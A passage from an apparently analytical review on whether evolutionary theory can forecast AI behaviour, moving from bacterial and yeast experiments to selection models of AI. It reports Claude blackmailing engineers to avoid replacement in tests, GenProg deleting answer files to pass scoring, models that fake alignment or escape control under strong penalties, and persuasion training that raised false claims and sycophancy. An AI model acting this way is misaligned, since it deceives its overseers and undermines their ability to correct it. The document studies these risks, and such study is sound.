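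In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated the delay by putting the crucial mutation into older bacteria from the same flask. The mutation gave the original strain an advantage of about 1 per cent, too little to compete with other mutations spreading at the time. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. It succeeded only after further mutations had made it useful again and competition had slowed.

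A different routine produced citrate eaters quickly. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, gave bacteria either citrate alone or citrate with so little other food that the other food ran out long before the next weekly transfer. They obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some of which had acquired the first mutations within 12 generations. Lenski's original strain produced several citrate eaters in 63 days. A forecaster who knew only that citrate was available and that eating it would help could have been wrong about the timing by tens of thousands of generations.

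Yeasts also show that it is easier to predict that organisms will become fitter than to predict how. N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, grew ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations in the conditions that an earlier team had used for baker's yeast. Both species became fitter, but mostly through changes in different genes, even though they share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. By analogy, it is safer to predict that AI systems will get better at whatever leads people to copy them than to predict how.

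### Whether AI meets the conditions for prediction

Researchers predicted these populations best when they knew the environment and the available variants, had measured fitness, and forecast only the near future. AI meets these conditions poorly, though better in some settings than in others.

Even a well-understood form of selection is hard to forecast in an unpredictable environment. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) compares two long studies of wild animals. In a species of stick insect, past records explained about 90 per cent of the later variation in how common each colour pattern was, because a pattern tends to do better when it is rare. For the beaks of a Galápagos finch, the figure was 14 per cent. Biologists know that droughts change which seeds are available and that the seeds determine which beaks work best, but they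 can't predict the droughts.

The environment of AI systems includes prices, laws, computer chips and customers' tastes, and developers change much of it on purpose. They may even change it because of a forecast. If researchers warn that flattering assistants will spread, a company that believes them may start testing for flattery, and the forecast will then fail.

Fitness is easier to measure in a flask than in a market. Lenski's team could measure it by letting two strains compete in the same solution for three days. A model's users and downloads are easy to count, but it may gain users because its owner cut the price. A company can separate the possible causes by giving randomly chosen customers versions that differ in only one way, but outsiders usually can't.

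The most exact prediction that Wortel and colleagues describe relied on knowing which mutations were possible. In 19 of 20 HIV patients treated with only the drug 3TC, the same mutation took over the virus population within three months. Few mutations could make the virus resistant to the drug, and one of them worked very well. AI developers, by contrast, can introduce designs that nobody has tried and change many features at once. Their plans can still make some changes easier to foresee than mutations. If every large company is working on agents that handle longer tasks, next year's agents will probably do so. But that forecast comes from knowing what engineers want, and evolutionary theory adds little to it.

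Animal breeders also direct selection, and over short periods they can predict its results with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the expected change in the next generation, h² is the trait's heritability, and S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the population. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 2 litres of milk a day more than the average, and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should give about 0.6 litres more. The equation leaves out any consistent change between parents and offspring that selection doesn't cause, such as the effect of retraining an AI, which a forecaster would have to estimate separately.

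Hendrycks is forecasting far ahead, because the change he fears most comes after AIs have begun to design other AIs. He also has no past cases to draw on, because no society has handed over control to AI before. Most evolutionary predictions, according to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, rest on identifying conditions thought to produce the same outcome repeatedly. For instance, sea-dwelling sticklebacks have often lost armour after colonising fresh water, so biologists can predict that the next colonists will lose it too.

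Selection is also less predictable in small populations, where chance matters more. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so one lawsuit or failed training run could end a lineage regardless of its traits. Statistical prediction is better suited to the thousands of modified versions of open-weight models, and to small experiments such as the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where the payment rule stayed fixed.

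People can sometimes make evolution more predictable by controlling it. Wortel and colleagues describe bacteria that researchers had engineered to make formate, a useful chemical. Production fell within days, because making formate left fewer resources for growth. The researchers then used a model of the bacteria's metabolism to find gene deletions that tied growth to making formate, and production held steady for a month. An AI developer could similarly release only versions that pass honesty tests. The developer could then predict more confidently that honesty would persist, provided models couldn't pass the tests dishonestly.

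### The critique of adaptive storytelling

Explaining a trait after it has appeared is much easier than predicting it. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits and invented a use for each one. They wrote that when one story failed, biologists tried another, and often accepted a story just because it sounded plausible.

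The title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Setting a round dome on arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. These spaces are an unavoidable by-product of the arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had created them for the mosaics. Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's novel *Candide*, makes the same mistake when he says that noses exist to support spectacles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection was important, but argued that a trait may also be a by-product, an accident, or the result of limits on how a body can develop.

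In test scenarios, Claude blackmailed engineers to avoid being replaced. Kutasov and colleagues suggested that it was repeating a pattern from human fiction. If so, the blackmail was a by-product of learning to predict text. An adaptive explanation would be that models that resist replacement survive and so become more common, but nobody had chosen to copy Claude because it blackmailed engineers.

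Adaptive reasoning does more than explain traits after the fact when it rules something out in advance, as Alexander's did. A eusocial mammal that lived in treetops and ate insects would have counted against his reasoning. Hendrycks's list of traits that will spread is harder to contradict because it fits either outcome when customers choose between an assistant they can easily switch off and one they can't: the first would spread because it was useful, the second because it was hard to remove. The list would make a risky prediction only if it specified which trait would win when the two conflict.

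### Darwinism in economics and culture

Companies make and sell AI models, so the record of Darwinian theory in economics may be as relevant as its record in biology. In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), the economist Geoffrey Hodgson and the organisation researcher Thorbjørn Knudsen argue that variation, inheritance and selection operate literally in economies, a view they call "generalised Darwinism". Their examples of what evolves include business routines, such as a bank's procedure for approving loans. Routines differ between firms, spread when firms train staff or imitate rivals, and become rarer when the firms that use them fail. Managers choose many routines deliberately, but Hodgson and Knudsen argue that those choices also have causes and that selection still acts on the results.

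They don't present these principles as a forecasting method. In a 2006 paper they argued that generalised Darwinism was necessary but "not enough", because each subject also needs its own account of how inheritance and selection work. An economist can use the principles to decide to study how loan procedures spread, but not to predict which procedure will be common in ten years.

Lewontin, whose three conditions underlie the AI forecasts, came to reject Darwinian accounts of culture, although in 1970 he had allowed that inheritance might be cultural. In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia objected that culture doesn't come in separate units that can be counted like genes. People also absorb it from families, schools, employers and governments all at once, so it has no fixed rule of inheritance. Powerful institutions often decide what spreads. If a government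 bans a language from schools and fewer children learn it, the politics behind the ban explain the decline, and saying that the language had low fitness only redescribes it.

Fracchia and Lewontin's first two objections are weaker for AI than for culture, since anyone can count files of weights, and good records show which model a fine-tuned version came from. Their objection about power applies fully. If a company withdraws a model after a quarrel with a regulator, the model's fitness falls, but predicting the withdrawal would have required studying the company and the regulator. Hodgson and Knudsen could agree, because they ask for this kind of detail. They and Fracchia and Lewontin disagree mainly about whether the Darwinian description adds anything once those details are known.

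Evolutionary theory adds least where things persist without having offspring, as many firms do. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas and Capp (2026) describe a looser "selection for function", in which some arrangements of parts last longer than others, even where reproduction and inheritance are weak. They offer it as a description of such systems, not as a rival causal explanation. A large AI company that outlasts its competitors would fit the description, but we could infer little from that about how honest its next model will be.

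### Standards for arguments by analogy

When Hendrycks cites cuckoos, or Müller and his colleagues cite rabies, they are arguing by analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out standards for such arguments in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection.

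Paul Bartha refined these standards in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He requires a "prior association", a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the predicted one. He also requires "potential for generalisation", which means there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case and no critical difference that would break it. Meeting both requirements makes a conclusion plausible enough to take seriously, but doesn't establish how probable it is.

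In their PNAS paper, Müller and his co-authors predict that imperfect efforts to delete self-copying AIs will favour resistant ones, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Both cases involve many copies, differences that later copies inherit, and a method of removal that misses some copies. Biologists understand very well why incomplete removal favours resistance in bacteria, because the survivors multiply and pass on whatever protected them. The argument therefore passes Bartha's first test.

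Whether it passes the second depends on which AIs it is about. Agents that copied themselves on stolen computers could multiply after a failed purge, just as bacteria do. Commercial models can't, because when a company withdraws a faulty model, the remaining models don't reproduce to fill the gap, and the company decides what to release next. This difference is essential in Hesse's sense, so the analogy supports the forecast for escaped agents but not for products under their developers' control.

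Even for escaped agents, the comparison with antibiotic resistance gives no estimate of how fast resistance would spread. An agent that could rewrite its own code might adapt faster than bacteria, but exact copies share the same weaknesses, so one good method might catch them all. Evidence from antibiotics doesn't show which of these differences would matter more.

### Three uses of evolution in AI forecasts

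Forecasters use evolution in three ways, and each supports a different kind of claim. They can apply the theory literally, by treating AI systems as a population whose members vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates. They can build a formal model to derive what would happen under stated assumptions. Or they can argue by analogy from animals, viruses or human history.

| | Literal application | Formal model | Analogy |
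|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of change** | Yes, with data on copying and retraining | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Only as a possibility |
| **Conditions for a change** | Only the general ones | Yes, often exactly | Suggests some to examine |
| **Timing** | Over a short horizon, with measured rates | Only with measured rates | No |
| **Specific traits** | Only among known variants | Only traits included in the model | Suggests some to test for |

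If researchers found that customers copied flattering assistants twice as often as honest ones, and that the difference persisted after retraining, they could apply the theory literally and predict more flattery in the next generation. They couldn't predict whether flattery would lead to deception ten years later. Formal models such as Hamilton's rule can add precision. The rule specifies exactly how large b must be, compared with c, for helping to spread, but researchers can't use it to find the actual values of b and c in a market for AI agents.

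Hendrycks combines the first and third uses. He applies the theory literally to show that AI systems can evolve, but his claim that the survivors will be selfish relies heavily on comparisons with animals, so it has little more support than an analogy can give.

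## Mathematical models of when selection favours AI that serves people

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen asked on the blog Marginal Revolution for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument, noting that biology and economics are full of such models. He wanted it to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and Cowen doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can pay AIs by results, as employers do with workers they can't watch, and stop investing in any AI that shirks.

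Researchers have since built several models in which people's choices affect which AIs spread. These models develop Cowen's first idea much further than the second, because their AIs mostly follow inherited or learned habits and don't weigh the terms of a contract.

### Fisher's theorem and AIs that design their successors

The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection makes a population steadily fitter when offspring are exact copies of their parents. His theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself. The average fitness, w̄, then rises by Var(w)/w̄ each generation, where Var(w) is the variance of fitness across the population. Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 0.5. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since three-quarters of the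 next generation come from the fitter half and the new average is 2.5.

The theorem fails when mutation is common. Suppose one type leaves four copies, but only a quarter of them keep its advantages. Another type leaves two copies, and nine-tenths of them keep theirs. On average, the first type leaves one copy that keeps its advantages and the second leaves 1.8, so the second wins despite its lower fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

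In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London replaces mutation with deliberate redesign. Each AI is a program that designs its successors, and the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. People can't control which successors a program proposes, but they control how much computing power its descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness.

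Average fitness need not rise in this model, even though people control it. If every program can propose only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls towards zero because people can choose only among the designs that programs propose.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown to 3 times its original size and B's to 512 times. Harris measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a line grows per generation in the long run. If people always chose whichever AI performed best at the time, they could abandon the line that would have produced the best AIs later.

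Harris proves that fitness does rise to its maximum under two conditions. First, there is an upper limit to the fitness any program can reach. Second, every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9 every generation, so it eventually far outnumbers every line that grows more slowly. Average fitness therefore approaches the highest level any program can reach, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Without an upper limit, programs with a fitness of zero can keep reappearing in large numbers.

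Developers could come close to locking by keeping old versions and continuing to run them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier agents. But a locked copy also has to keep its fitness, which it will do only if people go on wanting the same things. If customers stopped paying for text and wanted video, a perfect copy of the best text model would lose its computing power. A company could measure how often it keeps old versions, but not how long customers' tastes will last.

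### When deceiving evaluators adds to fitness

No single quantity in Harris's model corresponds to alignment. Each program has a utility, meaning how much good it does people, which is related to its fitness only on average. If utility is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, the population's average utility ends up at the level typical of the fittest programs. This result isn't guaranteed if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because rare bad programs may still appear after nearly all the others have become fit.

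Harris then splits fitness into two parts that add together, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who hand out computing power. He assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both parts rise to their maximum in the long run. Suppose capability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception can earn it up to 1. The fittest possible program earns all 11 units, so it is as deceptive as possible even though deception supplies less than a tenth of its reward.

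This result depends on deception adding to fitness. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut their computing power, the most honest programs would gain the most from the second part, and the same theorem would predict honesty. Researchers can test which case applies by giving evaluators two equally capable versions of a model, one deceptive, and recording which one they keep. There is already some evidence that people reward deceptive behaviour.

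Harris proposes basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as a program's score on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgment. Nothing would then select for deceiving people in particular, though he accepts that programs might still find ways to cheat the task. GenProg's repair programs, for example, earned full marks from automatic scoring by deleting the answer files. Harris's approach would work best for skills such as proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for honesty or kindness, which have no such test.

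Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated how AI models evolve when the tests used to select them are imperfect. Each model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. A belief was deceptive if it scored well but did harm. Models with higher average scores were more likely to be copied into the next generation. Deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 per cent at the start to 35 per cent at the end when scores were unrelated to true value, but there were none when scores matched true value perfectly.

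The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 per cent whether selection was weak or strong, although it reached that level much sooner under strong selection. This counts against Hendrycks's use of the intensity of selection to predict selfishness. In the most complex version of the model, deception fell significantly without lowering test scores only when the evaluators became more accurate, the tests kept changing, and new beliefs could enter by mutation.

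In Eicher's simulation, "alignment" means a high test score. That is not what people would want the word to mean, so Eicher treats true value separately. The simulation's conclusion depends on the correlation between test scores and true value. Nobody can measure that correlation fully, because that would require knowing the true value of behaviour that the tests miss. Developers could estimate part of it by checking whether models with higher test scores cause fewer problems in use.

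Agents that search for their own improvements could make the problem worse. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution adapt to a change in the environment. In both Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution, agents pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, each agent also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution adapts slowest.

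Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, though with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But if the test has the wrong target, more variants only bring the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because agents that do badly in the real environment leave fewer copies, but Lo and Zhao warn that the correction may be slow. They assume that nobody fixes the target in the meantime, so their conclusion might not hold in a company whose staff compared test results with customers' complaints every month.

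### When human help favours aligned AI

Samuel Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by the same two authors, examines when this would be true. The individuals in its mathematical model are instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of an AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which lasts three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either aligned, giving up some of its resources to provide a service to people, or self-directed, using all of its resources to make more copies. Each lineage passes on its proportion of aligned instances.

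People help some instances with money, data or hardware in normal times. They also restore some after a shock, such as a power failure or a fault in shared weights, which hits every instance of a lineage at once. The model uses these symbols:

- **m** is the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation if nobody helps it.
- **c** is the fraction of those copies that an aligned instance gives up.
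- **B** is the reward for an instance that people help in normal times, as a fraction of m.
- **s** is the accuracy of human help. People help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- **r** is 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help both kinds equally and 1 if they help only aligned instances.
- **p** is the chance of a shock in any generation.
- **h_H** is the number of copies that people restore after a shock for each instance they help, and **h_A** is the number that the lineage restores for each instance by itself.

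| Average copies left | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c + sB) | sh_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s)h_H + h_A |

If people help AI instances regardless of how they behave, s is one half, and selection never favours alignment. Both kinds of instance then receive the same help, but only the aligned ones incur c. This holds even if aligned AI makes people richer and they spend the extra money on computers. Unless they give those computers to the AIs that helped them, lineages that did nothing benefit just as much. Butler's argument fails because an AI can depend on people in general without gaining anything from being kind to them.

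Subtracting the bottom row of the table from the top row gives m(rB − c) in a normal generation and rh_H after a shock. If s is more than one half and rB ≥ c, aligned instances do at least as well in a normal generation and better after a shock, so selection favours full alignment. The condition rB ≥ c resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human help in place of relatedness.

Suppose that c is 0.10 and s is 0.8, so r is 0.6. For simplicity, let m be 1 and start with 100 instances of each kind.

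| Reward (B) | rB | Copies from 100 aligned | Copies from 100 self-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 106 | 104 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 98 | 102 |

With the larger reward, rB is greater than c and the whole lineage becomes aligned. With the smaller reward, aligned instances become less common in normal times, and they can persist only if shocks are frequent enough.

#### Alignment as insurance

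*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, gives a simple example of why shocks matter. Each copy in a lineage must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, only the copies that completed the task reproduce. In the other 20 per cent, only those that observed the rule do. A copy that always completes the task has the best chance of reproducing, but a lineage made up of such copies dies out in the first generation where only rule-observing copies can reproduce. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent observe the rule. If each successful copy leaves two offspring, this lineage grows by about 21 per cent per generation on average, while one that splits its copies evenly doesn't grow at all.

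In the coevolution model, aligned instances provide the same kind of insurance, because people are more likely to restore them after a shock. When s is more than one half but rB is less than c, the aligned share that grows fastest is

p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where a negative answer means no alignment and an answer above 1 means full alignment. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is leakage, meaning help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The third reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself without people.

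With the smaller reward from the table and a shock in 2 per cent of generations, the benefit of the insurance is 0.51 and the loss from leakage is 0.33. The best aligned share is therefore about 0.18 if the lineage can't restore itself at all. It is zero if the lineage can restore more than about 11 copies for every 100 that people would restore.

This insurance works only if instances of one lineage behave differently and people treat them differently. In practice, a company that repairs a model's weights restores its well-behaved and badly behaved instances together, and a company that withdraws a model removes them all. The paper's appendix considers a lineage whose instances all act alike and so can't spread its risk. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the numbers above, it favours none, and the aligned share falls from 18 per cent to zero. The condition rB ≥ c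 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on insurance.

### How the incentive could disappear

Both kinds of incentive depend on what people do, and the coevolution model includes several ways they can weaken. A lineage can devote resources to restoring itself, and once this protects it with fewer resources than serving people does, selection favours self-restoration instead. The number of AIs can also grow faster than people's capacity to restore them, so that each instance can expect less help and benefits less from serving people.

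People may also stop choosing carefully. Finding out which AIs deserve help takes effort, and people who make no effort still get much of the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, selection removes the careful people. This is the least convincing part of the model because it treats carefulness as an inherited trait and would need many human generations to operate. Governments can use taxes to pay for AI testing, so careful checking doesn't have to survive by natural selection.

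#### Penalties that are too strong

People can also restrict AIs they judge to be self-directed. Suppose a penalty removes some fraction of such an AI's copies, evaluators misjudge one AI in ten, and serving people reduces an AI's copies by a tenth. Other AIs avoid the penalty by looking aligned, which reduces their copies by 15 per cent, or by escaping human control altogether, which reduces them by 20 per cent. The table shows growth relative to an AI that loses no copies.

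| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Only looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliant AIs do best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If it is weaker, AIs still benefit from directing themselves. If it is stronger, compliant AIs that evaluators misjudge lose so much that faking compliance becomes the better strategy.

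The upper limit exists because evaluators make mistakes. If they misjudged one AI in 20 instead of one in ten, compliance would beat faking even at a penalty of 100 per cent. Harris would remove human judgment from the process, but the coevolution model suggests that improving it would be enough, as long as faking took an AI more effort than complying.

#### What happens after control ends

Even successful control doesn't guarantee lasting alignment. Suppose people stop restricting AIs and help all of them equally, aligned behaviour reduces the number of copies an AI makes by 5 per cent, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned AIs to self-directed ones would then fall by about 92 per cent over that time, because 0.95 to the power of 50 is about 0.08.

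Later training could have a similar effect on an agent that learns. In the companion model, an agent counts how often its environment has rewarded the task and how often it has rewarded good conduct, and acts accordingly. Brennan and colleagues call this "socialization" when people provide the rewards. Suppose people have rewarded good conduct 90 times and the task 10 times. The agent will favour good conduct, but 80 rounds of training that rewards only the task would make the counts equal. With ten times as much initial experience in the same proportions, this would take 800 rounds. An agent that remembered only its last 50 experiences would forget everything people had taught it after 50 rounds of the new training.

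In this companion model, an AI is "aligned" if it does each thing as often as people reward it. The same process would teach bad conduct equally well if people rewarded it. The model's main assumption is that copies that choose wrongly leave no offspring. If they leave some, the best mixture of behaviours changes. Researchers could measure how often people reward each kind of behaviour, but few real products have such all-or-nothing outcomes.

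#### Whether the coevolution model could be measured

In the coevolution model, "alignment" means providing a service to people at some sacrifice to itself, for whatever reason. An AI that helped people only because it gained copies by doing so would count as fully aligned. The conclusions depend mainly on how accurately people direct their help to AIs that benefit them, and on how well AIs can manage without that help. Researchers could estimate the accuracy by checking whether companies and customers keep the models that independent tests show are beneficial. The chance of a shock that destroys every instance of a lineage unless people restore it is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of such failures.

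The model also includes a required share of aligned AIs, below which AI's harm to people eventually outweighs its benefits as AIs become more numerous. If an aligned instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and their total effect on people has no limit, the required share is one half, so the 18 per cent in the earlier example would be far too low. But AIs that can't restore themselves could not drive people to extinction in this model, because they would collapse as people declined.

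Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values that looked plausible, assuming that AIs couldn't restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations when people gave no rewards in normal times, and in 36 per cent when the reward was a fifth of an instance's normal yield. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges without data, so these percentages are not probabilities, but comparing them is useful. Customers do pay for AI that serves them, so the case without rewards is unlike the present world. Cowen's first idea amounts to saying that B is large. His critics could reply that people reward what pleases them, and that r is small if pleasing people and benefiting them often differ.

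### Could AI become moral by convergence?

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues, more hopefully, that morality is a good solution to problems that any intelligent social being will face. It compares this to convergent evolution, through which sharks and dolphins separately developed streamlined bodies. A social species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out, so any social species is likely to develop a rule against such killing. AIs might keep the moral sense they absorb from human writing, or work out a similar one themselves, as long as they live in a society where cooperation benefits everyone.

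Sekatskaya raises the serious objection that an AI that could rewrite its own weights might delete anything that stood in its way, whereas people can't easily remove their moral sense. The reply is a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if taking it brought a reward and no risk of punishment, because they judge the result by their current values. An AI that truly held moral values might refuse to delete them for the same reason.

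This is a good account of what one agent might choose, but evolution depends on what happens across a population. Suppose one AI in 1,000 takes the pill that deletes its moral sense, and its line then grows 10 per cent faster per generation than the others. After 73 generations, half of all AIs will belong to that line, even though the other 999 refused. Refusal protects the population only if deleting the moral sense brings no growth advantage. In the coevolution model, people must reward moral AIs accurately and generously enough for this to hold, so convergence doesn't remove the need for the condition rB ≥ c.

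Mutual benefit is not enough either, because selection doesn't favour the lineages that provide a benefit if every lineage receives it. The rule against killing members of one's own group also may not protect people, because AIs might not count them as members of theirs.

Besides appealing to convergence, Sekatskaya argues that AIs forced to obey will only pretend to share human values, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" to give them better reasons to cooperate. Under it, deleting an AI would be a crime, and AIs would own their weights and the computing power they need. In return, they would pay taxes and answer for their actions in court. AIs would still need people to run power grids and supply chains, and they would help restrain any AI that tried to take over.

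In the coevolution model, this contract's two main rights would weaken the incentive to be aligned. An AI that owned its computing power could restore itself more easily, which would raise h_A. If the law protected every AI from deletion, people would have fewer ways to treat helpful and harmful AIs differently, which would lower r. Courts could partly offset this by fining harmful AIs, if they could identify them.

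Sekatskaya could answer that the AIs in these models don't understand laws or fear punishment, but future AIs may. The coevolution paper accepts that more capable AIs might anticipate selection and deliberately adapt to it. But such an AI could also behave like the agent in Hendrycks's example that only tries to avoid getting caught, so the contract, like the penalties, would depend on accurate detection.

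## Which traits AI developers and users select for now

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately people reward good conduct in AI. A trait can become more common through selection, when people keep the variants that have it and drop the others. It can also become more common because training instilled it or a developer decided to build it in. In the Price equation, training and design decisions mostly count as transmission.

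### Heredity among open models

Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models, has an unusually full record of which models were built from which. A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model can tag it with the name of its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model had 18 children, but only two of those had children of their own, so some variants leave far more descendants than others.

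The team measured resemblance by comparing the words in each model's metadata, a short record of details such as its licence, languages and task. Related models were much more alike than models picked at random, so these traits meet Lewontin's heredity condition.

However, siblings were more like each other than like their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child changed one trait in ten at random, it would match its parent on 90 per cent of traits and its sibling on only about 81 per cent. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, two developers might each fine-tune the same eight-language model for English alone.

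Laufer and colleagues found that child models supported fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. The children's documentation was about half as long as their parents', and much of it came from automatic templates. About 15 per cent of children had a different licence from their parent, and 84 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones. Some changes may have broken the parent's licence terms.

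The team suggests that the trends reflect market pressures and developers' habits. But a consistent difference between parent models and their children is a feature of transmission, the "developmental bias" that Hendrycks's conditions rule out. Selection would appear as some kinds of model leaving more copies or descendants than others. For licences, transmission and selection may even act in opposite directions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with fully open licences have received a falling share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly because models whose licences restrict some uses have gained. Users may not care about the licence, though, and may simply want popular models that happen to have such restrictions.

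A permissive licence would be selfish from the gene's point of view if it led to more copies, but the download figures contain no evidence that it does. Licences and language tags also don't indicate whether a model lies or flatters. The study shows that AI lineages exist and that people steer them strongly, but not whether models inherit selfish behaviour.

### Models trained to win over an audience

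In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write product sales pitches, election campaign statements, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every message. Another language model played twenty people with different personal profiles, who each commented on the two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority preferred and to predict the audience's comments.

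They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, and how many messages an automated checker flagged as containing false claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won | False before training | False after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
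| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also used more populist rhetoric.

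The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which make the effect look larger. The most striking is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. For elections, the abstract also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, although the two results came from different training runs.

The falsehoods can explain only part of the models' success. The share of Llama's pitches that were false rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. For Qwen's posts, falsehoods would account for at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. Unless the checker missed many false claims, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier writing, and some of the falsehoods may have been a by-product. Llama's social media posts became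 more popular while containing fewer false claims, so a model can become more popular without deceiving its audience more.

In El and Zou's test with real people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases. But the simulated customers who shaped the training saw only the pitches. They couldn't check a claim, return a product or complain to a regulator, although El and Zou note that some pitches might be illegal in the United States. The experiment therefore resembles a market with very poor detection, where Hendrycks expects deceptive agents to do best.

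This was direct training, because the audience chose between messages and no model replaced another. A false pitch would be selfish in Hendrycks's sense if it misled buyers and the seller then ordered more copies of the model that wrote it. Boudry and Friederich's definition of selfishness requires the model to have survival as a goal, and a false pitch gives no reason to think it does.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

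OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

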